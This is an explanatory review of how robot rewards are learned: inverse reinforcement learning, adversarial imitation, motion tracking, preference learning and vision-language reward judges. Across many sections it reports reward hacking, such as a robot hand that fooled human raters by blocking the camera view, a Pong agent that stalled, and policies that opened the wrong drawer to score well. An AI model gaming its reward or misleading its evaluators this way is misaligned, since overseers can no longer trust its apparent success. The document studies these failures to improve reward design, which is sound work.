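The fitness measure needs the most care, because the search selects whatever scores highest on it. People who tune a reward by hand usually watch the robot and may notice that it is hopping backwards. An automatic search can go through dozens of policies with nobody watching, so it may select one that exploits a flaw in the measure. Xu and colleagues fix their success criteria before the search, so the language model can't make the task easier by rewriting them. But a language model also helps write those criteria, and fixing them doesn't help if they are wrong from the start.

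BIRD predicts that better language models will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the fitness or the feedback. Including it would require agreement on what counts as natural. The correlation between its two raters' judgements was 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally.

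## Learning the reward from demonstrations

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. A person can guide a robot's arm through placing a plate in a rack without specifying a maximum speed. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from such demonstrations, and the robot then trains with that reward function.

A simpler alternative is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to output the demonstrator's action in each situation. Demonstrations give a cloned policy little guidance in situations they didn't cover, whereas a learned reward could still show which outcome is better. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a learned reward may also carry over to a different robot with a similar problem.

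### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions make an observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every behaviour then has the same total reward.

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and so does adding the potential-based shaping terms that designers use to speed up learning. Demonstrations also give no evidence about situations that never came up. For example, a robot can't learn how bad spilling is from someone who only carries empty cups.

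Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, which makes all behaviour equally good. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on such margins have trouble with imperfect demonstrators, because there may be no reward that makes their behaviour clearly better than everything else.

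### The maximum-entropy method

Ziebart and colleagues assume that the demonstrator tends to choose paths with high rewards, but not always the best one. They describe each path ζ by its features f(ζ), such as the number of left turns, and take its reward to be the weighted sum θᵀf(ζ). The learner's average features should match the demonstrator's, written f̃. Many probability distributions over paths would do that, so they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. This avoids favoring some paths over others more than is needed to match the demonstrations.

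To find it, one maximises the following over the probabilities P(ζ):

−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θᵀ(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

The first part is the entropy. The second makes the features match, and the third makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θᵀf(ζ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θᵀf(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the normalising constant, the sum of the exponential over all possible paths. The multipliers θ that enforce the match are also the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

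The program then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is θᵀf̃ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

Each update adjusts the reward's weights based on the demonstrator's average features minus the learner's. If the learner turns left more often than the demonstrator, the weight for left turns goes down. The updates stop when the averages are equal.

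Suppose there are two routes, A and B, and a demonstrator takes A three times in four. Let the single feature be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that θ is the difference in reward between them. With θ at 0, the learner takes A half the time, and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.25, the learner takes A 56 percent of the time, and the next step is 0.19. θ converges to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where exp(θ) = 3 and the learner is three times as likely to take A as B.

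A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it predicts that the demonstrator takes each route half the time. But the method finds only the difference between the two routes' rewards, so 101.10 and 100 fit as well as 1.10 and 0. If the demonstrator always took A, the program would need a penalty on large weights to stop θ from growing forever. If A is both shorter than B and free of grass, we can't tell from these choices which of the two mattered.

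Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using 22 features of roads and turns that people still had to choose. The predicted routes shared 79 percent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72 percent for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

The formula above applies to actions whose outcomes are certain. *Maximum causal entropy* extends it to actions whose outcomes depend on chance. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call this version the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

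### Estimating the sum for a robot arm

Pittsburgh's road network has about 300,000 segments, few enough for a program to compute the normalising constant by working backwards from the destination. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a program can't add them all up. It would also have to train a new policy after every change to the weights to find out what the learner would do.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, solved both problems by estimating the constant from M movements τⱼ that the robot tries:

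Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

R is the learned reward, and q(τⱼ) is the probability that the current controller produces the movement τⱼ. Dividing by q stops movements from counting more just because the controller tries them often. The estimate is poor if the controller rarely tries movements with a high reward, since these make up most of the sum. The method therefore alternates between updating the reward using the latest movements and improving the controller a little on the new reward, so that the next movements are more informative.

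Finn and colleagues used a neural network as the reward. It takes in positions and velocities, so nobody has to choose features. Such a flexible function can fit the demonstrations in many wrong ways. To limit this, they penalised rewards that change abruptly over time and rewards that fall as a demonstration proceeds.

They tested the method on a physical PR2, a research robot with two arms. For each task, people guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations. The success rates were:

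| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy learned together with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

With a hand-written reward for the plate task, the robot moved fast but so aggressively that it cracked a plate during training.

The drop to 34 percent shows a weakness of the learned reward. It was accurate near the movements the robot had tried while learning it, but a new policy for a new cup position could go wrong elsewhere. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward in such cases. The robot still learns to pour, but the designer doesn't get a reusable reward, which was one reason not to simply clone the behaviour.

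### Replacing the sum with a classifier

*Adversarial* methods do not need to compute the normalising constant. They train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's movements from the robot's. The robot receives a reward for movements that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. As the robot improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences.

If the classifier sees equally many examples of both, its best possible estimate that a posture came from the demonstrator is

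D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_robot)

where p_demo and p_robot are how often the posture occurs in each set. It follows that

ln(D / (1 − D)) = ln(p_demo / p_robot)

A posture that is four times as common in the demonstrations as in the robot's behavior has a D of 0.8 and earns ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while one that is four times as common in the robot's behavior earns −1.39. Once the robot matches the demonstrator perfectly, every posture earns zero, which is the uninformative solution that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. The classifier's reward can guide the robot during training, but a new robot couldn't learn from the final version.

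*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, introduced this approach, and *adversarial motion priors* apply it to short pieces of movement. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a common form of the reward, which is limited to between 0 and 1:

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

Here D is a score instead of a probability. A score of 1 earns the full reward, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing. The total reward also includes a designer-written term for forward speed and penalties for drifting sideways, rotating and exceeding joint limits. The designer thus still specifies what the robot should achieve, while the demonstrations influence how it moves.

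Training can fail if the classifier becomes too good too early. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the recordings. Before a humanoid can learn from a recording of a person, a program has to convert the movement to the robot's joints, and in the converted movement the feet may slide along the floor or sink into it. A simulated robot can't move like that, so the classifier can recognise the recordings by these flaws alone. It then gives low scores to everything the robot does, and the scores barely separate the robot's better movements from its worse ones.

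### Tracking recorded motion

Seo and colleagues used *motion tracking* to train a G1 to dance, and Zakka and colleagues used it for a triple spin kick. The recording supplies a target posture for each moment, and the designer writes a formula that scores how close the robot is to it, so the reward isn't inferred from the recording.

Zhang and colleagues use a typical formula with six terms, for the position and orientation of the robot's base and for the positions, orientations and two kinds of velocity of its body parts. The position term for the body parts is

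exp(−(error / 0.3 m)²)

An error of 10 centimetres scores 0.89 and an error of 30 centimetres scores 0.37. The orientation term falls to 0.37 at 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. The designer chooses these numbers and the weights to set how much a misplaced hand matters compared with a twisted one, because the recording doesn't provide this information. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) uses the same approach for a robot hand, with a separate weight and rate of decay for each point on the fingers.

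Part of the reward design can be automated. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) trains a classifier to tell the list of tracking errors from a list of zeros, and uses its score as the reward. The classifier gives the most weight to whichever errors the simulated body hasn't yet corrected, so the designer doesn't have to tune the weights, but still decides which errors go on the list.

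Tracking seems to work better than a classifier for copying a movement closely. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, compared a tracking reward with GAIL on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, using 12 recordings and five training runs for each. The median error with the tracking reward was about 1.8 times lower for joint positions, and 1.8 to 2.2 times lower for the positions and rotations of body parts. The test favours tracking because it measures much the same thing as the tracking reward. But timing alone doesn't explain the difference, since tracking also did better on a measure that ignores whether a movement comes early or late.

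A robot that can only track a recorded motion is of little use when the task changes, for example when a cup has moved since the recording. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for hands with several fingers in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*. Motion tracking produces movements that look human but can't depart from the one recording, while rewarding only the goal leads to unnatural and unreliable finger movements. The researchers train policies that pursue a goal but start from a few seconds of recorded human motion. The skills include turning an object within the hand, and throwing and catching it.

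### Humanoids, grippers and touch

Zhang and colleagues combine tracking with a classifier by training two policies side by side in simulation. The first tracks the recordings using movements that obey the simulated physics. The second learns the task, and a classifier rewards it for moving like the first. Because the classifier compares two simulated robots, it can no longer use flaws in the recordings to tell them apart.

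They put the task policies on a physical PM01, a humanoid that weighs 42 kilograms and stands about 1.5 metres tall, using 23 of its joints. The robot walked, crawled, climbed stairs and did a forward flip. After training with a recording of someone climbing a 40-centimetre box, it also climbed a 56-centimetre one, without a sensor to measure the box's height. When a leg missed the top, the robot tried again. From one recording of getting up, it learned to recover from pushes, taking a few steps after a gentle push and getting back up after one that knocked it over.

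With the same short task rewards, adversarial motion priors failed even in simulation. In the getting-up task, the robot ended up bent over and propped on its head. Both methods learned to walk when the written reward was more detailed, but the new method reduced the mechanical energy used for walking by about half at 0.5 metres per second and by only 10 percent at 1.5 metres per second. When the task was just to copy a recording, the new method was more accurate on only seven of twelve clips, so its main advantage is in tasks where the robot has to depart from the recording.

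The designers still wrote much of the reward. For the box climb, the task policy had eight penalties and two task terms, one for raising the body and one for getting the feet on top. The tracking policy had the six-term tracking formula. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the tracking policy for resembling the task policy. When they removed the tracking reward, so that the two policies only had to resemble each other, both failed.

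In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of physical robot arm with grippers without a written reward. The arms learned from observations of the task, without simulation or a record of the demonstrator's actions. The program learns a reward that is high for changes seen in the demonstrations and low for changes the robot has caused. It keeps comparing the demonstrations with the robot's old attempts as well as its new ones, which helps stop the reward from becoming the same everywhere. The robot also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to compare plans before it moves.

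The table gives the success rates on three tasks. Behaviour cloning received the demonstrator's actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning received both the actions and a reward.

| Task | Inferred reward, best version | Inferred reward, last version | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% | 0% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
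| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% | 0% |

Learning to pick up and place the object took less than 40 minutes. Han and colleagues found the best version by testing several and comparing their success rates, so the last version better indicates what a user would get without such tests. The last version still did far better than behaviour cloning at picking and placing, but much worse at pushing the block.

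Demonstrations can also supply only the part of a reward that is hardest to write. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded readings from the touch sensors on a two-fingered gripper during successful and failed attempts. They trained a network to estimate from these recordings how much of the task was complete. The training target was 0.5 halfway through a successful recording and 0 throughout a failed one. They also played successful recordings backwards from some point, so that the network would learn to lower its estimate when the robot undoes its work.

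They added this estimate to a task reward that had no terms for a firm grasp or precise contact. On a physical arm, success at picking up a cube rose from 37 to 97 percent. In simulation, success at threading a nut rose from 34 to 56 percent, and a touch reward learned from placing boxes also helped the robot learn to place cans. One drawback of using time to measure progress is that if a demonstrator always hesitates at the same point, the robot can earn reward for hesitating there.

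The grippers in these two studies have far fewer joints than a humanoid or a human-like hand. The best humanoid results still rely on task terms and penalties written by a designer, so there is not yet comparable evidence that an inferred reward alone is enough for a robot with many joints.

### The need for a model of the demonstrator

Each of these methods assumes a relationship between a person's behaviour and what the person wants. The maximum-entropy method assumes that the probability of a choice falls exponentially with the reward lost by making it. People also act from habit, misjudge distances and get tired.

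Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate what someone values from the mistakes that person makes. The demonstrator who takes route A three times in four could

- prefer A by 1.10 and usually choose correctly,
- prefer B by 1.10 and usually choose wrongly, or
- have no preference and follow a habit.

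All three explanations predict the same choices, so further demonstrations cannot distinguish between them. Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the true one either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one, or simpler.

Even two sensible models of how a person chooses can lead to different rewards from the same demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three routes, two of which begin with the same road. If a driver takes each route a third of the time, all three have the same reward under their own model. In another model, the driver chooses one turn at a time, judging each turn by the best route that follows it. With equal rewards, this driver would take the separate route half the time. To match the actual choices, the two routes with the shared road must each have an extra reward of ln 2, or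 about 0.69.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study which errors in the model matter. An error about how consistently the demonstrator chooses can be harmless. If the demonstrator is half as consistent as the program assumes, the true difference between the routes is 2.20 instead of 1.10, but A is still better. Skalse and Abate find that some other errors can lead to a very wrong reward even when they are mild.

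A wrong discount factor is one of the harmful errors. Suppose placing a plate gently is worth 10 and takes five seconds, while shoving it into the rack is worth 6 and takes one. An impatient person who discounts by 20 percent per second values gentle placement at 3.3 and shoving at 4.8, so they shove the plate. A robot that watches them and assumes a discount of 1 percent per second would conclude that shoving is worth at least 96 percent as much as gentle placement, when the true figure is 60 percent.

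One response is to add assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude only that inferring a reward from behaviour needs assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself. For example, a designer can reasonably assume that someone who guides a robot's arm to a dish rack intends roughly what the arm does. This assumption is safer for a short task with a skilled demonstrator than for a whole day of someone's life. It is still the designer's belief, but about the demonstrator instead of the floor or the robot.

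Another reply is that a robot often doesn't need the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a robot that matches the demonstrator's average feature values earns as much as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee holds even if the demonstrator isn't rational, but only where the robot can match those averages, and a robot that relies on it also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. A robot that has to do better than the demonstrator, or work somewhere very different, needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

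Researchers can also collect other kinds of evidence. The failed attempts that Wu and colleagues used are labelled, so the program doesn't have to guess whether the person meant to drop the cube. People can compare two of the robot's behaviours and say which is better, although they can make mistakes about that too.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

A robot may be able to learn what people want without watching them. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of Alice, who asks her robot to go to a purple door. The written reward mentions only the door, and the shortest way there goes through a vase. But Alice has been living with the vase, and it is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now. Similarly, a basket of apples near a tree suggests that she wants apples picked, because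 they can't have got into the basket by themselves.

The method treats the room's current state s₀ as the result of Alice's past actions. It looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most probable:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), summed over all past paths that end in s₀

The maximum-causal-entropy model gives the probability of each path. A state that takes effort to maintain, such as an intact vase, is unlikely unless Alice values it. Dust on the vase is likely under almost any reward, so the robot doesn't infer that she likes dust.

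Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and would have walked through the vase half the time if she didn't care about it. Without that care, the vase would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, so its survival is strong evidence that she does care. If the vase stands in a corner that she would cross only once in a hundred trips, it would have a 90 percent chance of surviving even if she didn't care, so the robot learns almost nothing from its survival. Shah and Krasheninnikov found this limitation in one of their test rooms.

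Inverse reward design can make a robot cautious about things that were absent when the designer wrote the reward, while the state of a room gives evidence about things that were present but that nobody thought to mention. To use this evidence, Shah and Krasheninnikov take a weighted sum of the written reward and the reward inferred from the room. This can go wrong if Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to tidy it, because the inferred reward gives no reason to tidy. Shah and Krasheninnikov think the robot should ideally notice such conflicts and ask her.

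They tested the method only in small grid worlds in which the robot knew the result of every action. In a real kitchen, a humanoid would first have to learn how cups break and how people move around before it could work out what had happened there. It would also need to know how long people had been using the room, since a vase that arrived this morning is intact whether or not anyone cares about it.

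## Learning the reward from judgements of the robot's behaviour

*Preference learning* fits a reward function to people's judgements of which of two attempts at a movement came closer to the goal. People can often judge movements that they can't perform. Almost anyone can compare two attempts at a backflip by a one-legged robot, for example, even though nobody can show the robot how to do one. The method doesn't need demonstrations or a list of reward terms, but someone still has to tell the judges what to look for.

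### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to neural networks and simulated robots. Their program repeats five steps:

1. The robot moves under its current policy, and the program takes clips of one to two seconds from the recordings.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
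3. The program adjusts the reward function, a neural network, so that it predicts the answers collected so far. It ignores pairs that the person couldn't judge.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy with the new rewards.
5. The program picks new pairs of clips from the robot's latest behaviour.

To predict a choice, the reward function uses the *Bradley–Terry formula*, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

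P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards at every step of clip A. If people prefer A to clip B nine times in ten, exp(R(A) − R(B)) must be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so A's total reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 higher than B's. If they prefer A 99 times in 100, the difference is 4.60. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

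The maximum-entropy method for demonstrations makes the same assumption about choices, but it has to sum over all possible movements. When a rater chooses between two clips, the sum has only two terms, so the reward is much easier to fit.

Each comparison depends only on the clips' total rewards. A clip may have 60 steps, and the difference of 2.20 could come from 0.037 at every step or from one good moment. Only comparisons with other clips can distinguish the two. Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change what the robot learns. If the reward is negative at every step, the robot may do best by falling early to end the attempt. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and didn't let any attempt end early. Another reason to prevent early endings was that ending an attempt when the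 robot falls gives it information about the task that didn't come from the raters.

According to the formula, people almost never choose a much worse clip, but real raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time. If raters prefer one clip nine times in ten, the implied difference in reward is then ln 17 ≈ 2.83, which is larger than it would be without this assumption, because random answers account for half of the choices of the worse clip.

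The program can also save the raters' time by choosing informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough measure of how much the program would learn from an answer, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

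Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks while hiding the usual reward from the robots. After 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained with the usual reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better than perfectly consistent answers computed from that reward, probably because the raters' instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright provided useful guidance.

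A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and jump again from about 900 comparisons, although the movement had no usual reward. The comparisons took less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward for the same movement that took two hours to write by hand. This reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, and it produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so the result shows what well-informed raters can achieve.

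The raters had to answer throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward captured only part of the goal, because the robot later did things nobody had judged. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever.

People can also misjudge a robot's behaviour because of the camera's view. OpenAI reports that a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, because the raters rewarded what looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because someone had noticed that the object wasn't in the hand.

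### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

A learned reward can be wrong even if every judgement used to learn it is correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with three simulated robot arms. For each task, a program made 52,326 comparisons using a known true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers fitted a reward to these comparisons, tested it on new comparisons and used it to train a policy.

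| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones. In the feeding task, the poor policy scored 277 in total and the good one 124. The policies were therefore poor because the learned rewards were wrong, not because training had failed to optimise them.

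In almost all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. As long as the spoon stays in front, rewarding a lower x ranks the clips the same way as rewarding a smaller distance |x|. The network learned to reward a lower x, which gives a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth a better score than one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin because fast movement had been slightly more common in the good clips.

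Testing the reward on more clips of the same kind doesn't reveal the mistake. The reward is too high in places that the clips never showed, so the trained robot goes there.

A reward network also needs access to everything the judgements depend on. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded in 97 percent of attempts when the reward network received the positions of the food, and in 4 percent when it didn't. Without them, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet a policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food. A robot may therefore need better sensors to learn the reward than to perform the task.

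Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly helped the reaching arm, and that giving the network a direct signal for a completed scratch helped the scratching arm. Both remedies require the designer to choose features again. A penalty for behaviour unlike the clips made the results worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too.

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to learn rewards from a wider range of behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that build on large pretrained models. One of these models, Robometer, was trained on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, including failed and clumsy attempts. Such a model can also score attempts at new tasks without a person comparing clips for each task.

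### A vision-language model as the judge

The raters for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per comparison. A vision-language model can instead automatically score how well a video of the robot matches a written task, but the scores can be poor if the model is used without preparation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used such a model's yes-or-no answers to a generic prompt as the reward for a simulated robot assembling a nut. The model kept answering yes too early, so the reward rose during training even though the robot never completed the task.

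Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model specifically to judge robots' behaviour. They needed examples of failure, but public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so they made failed examples from successful videos. First, they changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. Second, they kept the instruction but cut the video short.

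Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (all requirements met). GPT-5 mini, a language model, described the videos and planned the new instructions. A second language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose score didn't fit. The researchers added real failures from RoboArena, a collection in which people had scored robots at work. They trained a larger and a smaller model, both called RoboReward, on the resulting set of about 45,000 examples.

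They tested 22 models, including these two, on 2,831 episodes that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average and GPT-5 mini by 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, was off by 0.91, and the worst model by 1.61. All the general models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. GPT-5 mini may also have come second partly because it helped make the labels.

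Training on artificial failures seems to have helped mainly with artificial failures. Without them, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 overall but stayed at about 0.80 on the RoboArena episodes. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena alone is too narrow because it covers only one kind of robot. They may be right, but confirming this would require natural failures from other robots.

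#### Progress scores and yes-or-no labels

Before building the large collection, Lee and colleagues compared types of reward on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to classify attempts as successes or failures, another to score progress on a continuous scale, and a third to score it in five levels. Robots trained with either progress score learned nearly as fast as those trained with the simulator's own record of success. Robots trained with the learned success-or-failure labels did much worse.

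The simulator's record was also a yes-or-no reward, so the problem must come from learning such a reward. This is probably because a wrong yes gives a failed attempt the full reward, while a progress score that is one level too high usually still places a failure below a success. The researchers chose five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous scale.

Lee and colleagues also trained robots with judges of different quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the robot's eventual success. This seems to conflict with the results of Tien and colleagues, whose accurate rewards led to terrible policies. One difference is that Tien and colleagues trained their robots from scratch, so the robots could end up far from any behaviour in the clips. Lee and colleagues started from policies trained on demonstrations and changed only the random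 input to those policies, so their robots probably stayed closer to behaviour that the judge could score correctly. The correlation is also a trend across good and bad judges, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular accurate judge is safe to train with.

#### Results on a physical arm

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical arm with six joints, giving it one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

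| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward was two trials behind the person on the drawer task, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The five-trial difference on the monkey task could also be chance, although it is consistent with the judge's measured errors. The improvement over the starting policy is impressive because both tasks were new to RoboReward.

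The Gemini model's mistakes were easy for people to spot. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed, and when the researchers asked it to describe the video, it included a grasp and a pull that never happened. It gave a successful pull 2 out of 5, and it gave full marks while the monkey was still hanging above the towel. The model seems to assume the usual ending for such a scene.

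### Scoring a whole attempt or every step

A single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which movements contributed to it. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to score individual video frames. They took videos of people and robots from 24 sources and labelled 11 evenly spaced frames in each, from 0.0 at the start to 1.0 at the end. Nobody had to judge the frames, because the researchers assumed that later ones were closer to the goal.

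They trained one model to estimate progress, one to identify which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one to detect whether the task is finished. The progress model takes about a third of a second per estimate, so during training they ran it only at every tenth step and reused the score in between. The comparison model takes about seven seconds because it generates an explanation first.

In simulation, they used these scores to improve a policy that had learned from demonstrations:

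| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.6% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| New progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

A policy trained on the sum of the three new models' scores reached 55.3 percent, less than with any of them alone. But the researchers trained only one policy with each reward, and repeated tests of the same policy typically varied by one to three points, so the order could easily change. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, which left little room for differences between the rewards. RoboReward was trained to grade finished attempts, so its low result here doesn't contradict its success on the physical arm.

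The results on physical robots were clearer. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts, used the progress model to select the good ones and trained the policy to imitate those. Success rose from 43 to 55 percent for stacking a can on a cube, from 47 to 62 percent for opening a drawer, and from 8 to 88 percent for pulling a tissue from a box. When they selected attempts with the same vision-language model before it was trained to judge progress, success at opening the drawer fell to 18 percent, although the tissue task reached 95. Selecting recordings can work with a less accurate judge than reinforcement learning needs, because the robot cannot search for behaviour that the judge overrates.

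Labels based on time are usually right in a successful demonstration, where later means closer to the goal, but they are wrong when a robot wastes time or drops what it was carrying. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which the robot moved without making progress or lost progress it had made. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them, but their step-by-step scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at sorting finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

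Some researchers, including the designers of the gripper's touch reward, teach a model that scores can fall by playing successful videos backwards. Liang and colleagues point out that real setbacks look different from reversed successes, since a dropped cup falls in the normal direction of time. Other researchers simulate failures and recoveries, but the model may then learn the peculiarities of the simulator.

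Errors in step-level scores can also add up. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 at every step to a robot that holds a toy above a towel without letting go. Over 50 steps the robot collects 40 points, more than it would get for finishing quickly if finishing ends the attempt. A designer can avoid this by using the score as a potential, which means rewarding the change in score from one step to the next. The robot then earns a total of 0.8 as its score rises from 0, and nothing for waiting. It still needs a separate, accurate reward for finishing.

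The best clip length for human raters is between a single frame and a whole attempt. Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the program more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening.

### Why the wrong drawer scores well

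In *CriticHack*, robots learned to open the wrong drawer, which shows that a judge can rank outcomes correctly and still reinforce the wrong behaviour. Before training, 17 percent of attempts succeeded, 14 percent opened the wrong drawer and 69 percent failed in other ways. The judge, Robometer, gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The other failures averaged only about 0.18, because most of them achieved very little.

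Training that keeps a policy near its starting point changes how often each kind of attempt happens, roughly according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means stronger training. With β at 0.5, and every attempt at the average score for its kind, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent. The wrong drawer rises from 14 to 23 percent. Both increase at the expense of the low-scoring failures, although successes have the highest score. In the actual training runs, they rose to 27 and 25 percent.

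So a rising success rate is not enough to show that a learned reward is sound. Training with RoboReward also raised both the success rate, by 6 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer, by 12. The error carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8 percent of trials before training, 24 percent after training with Robometer, and 10 percent after training with the simulator's record of success.

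*CriticHack* also tests a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the pictures again and has Robometer score the new ones. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if the robot had done nothing. Training with this reward raised success about as much as training with the simulator's record, and the robot opened the wrong drawer hardly more often than before. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 11 percent of trials. The fix needs no labelled failures, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. It wouldn't help if the robot handled the right object too roughly.

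### Written criticism for a body with 700 muscles

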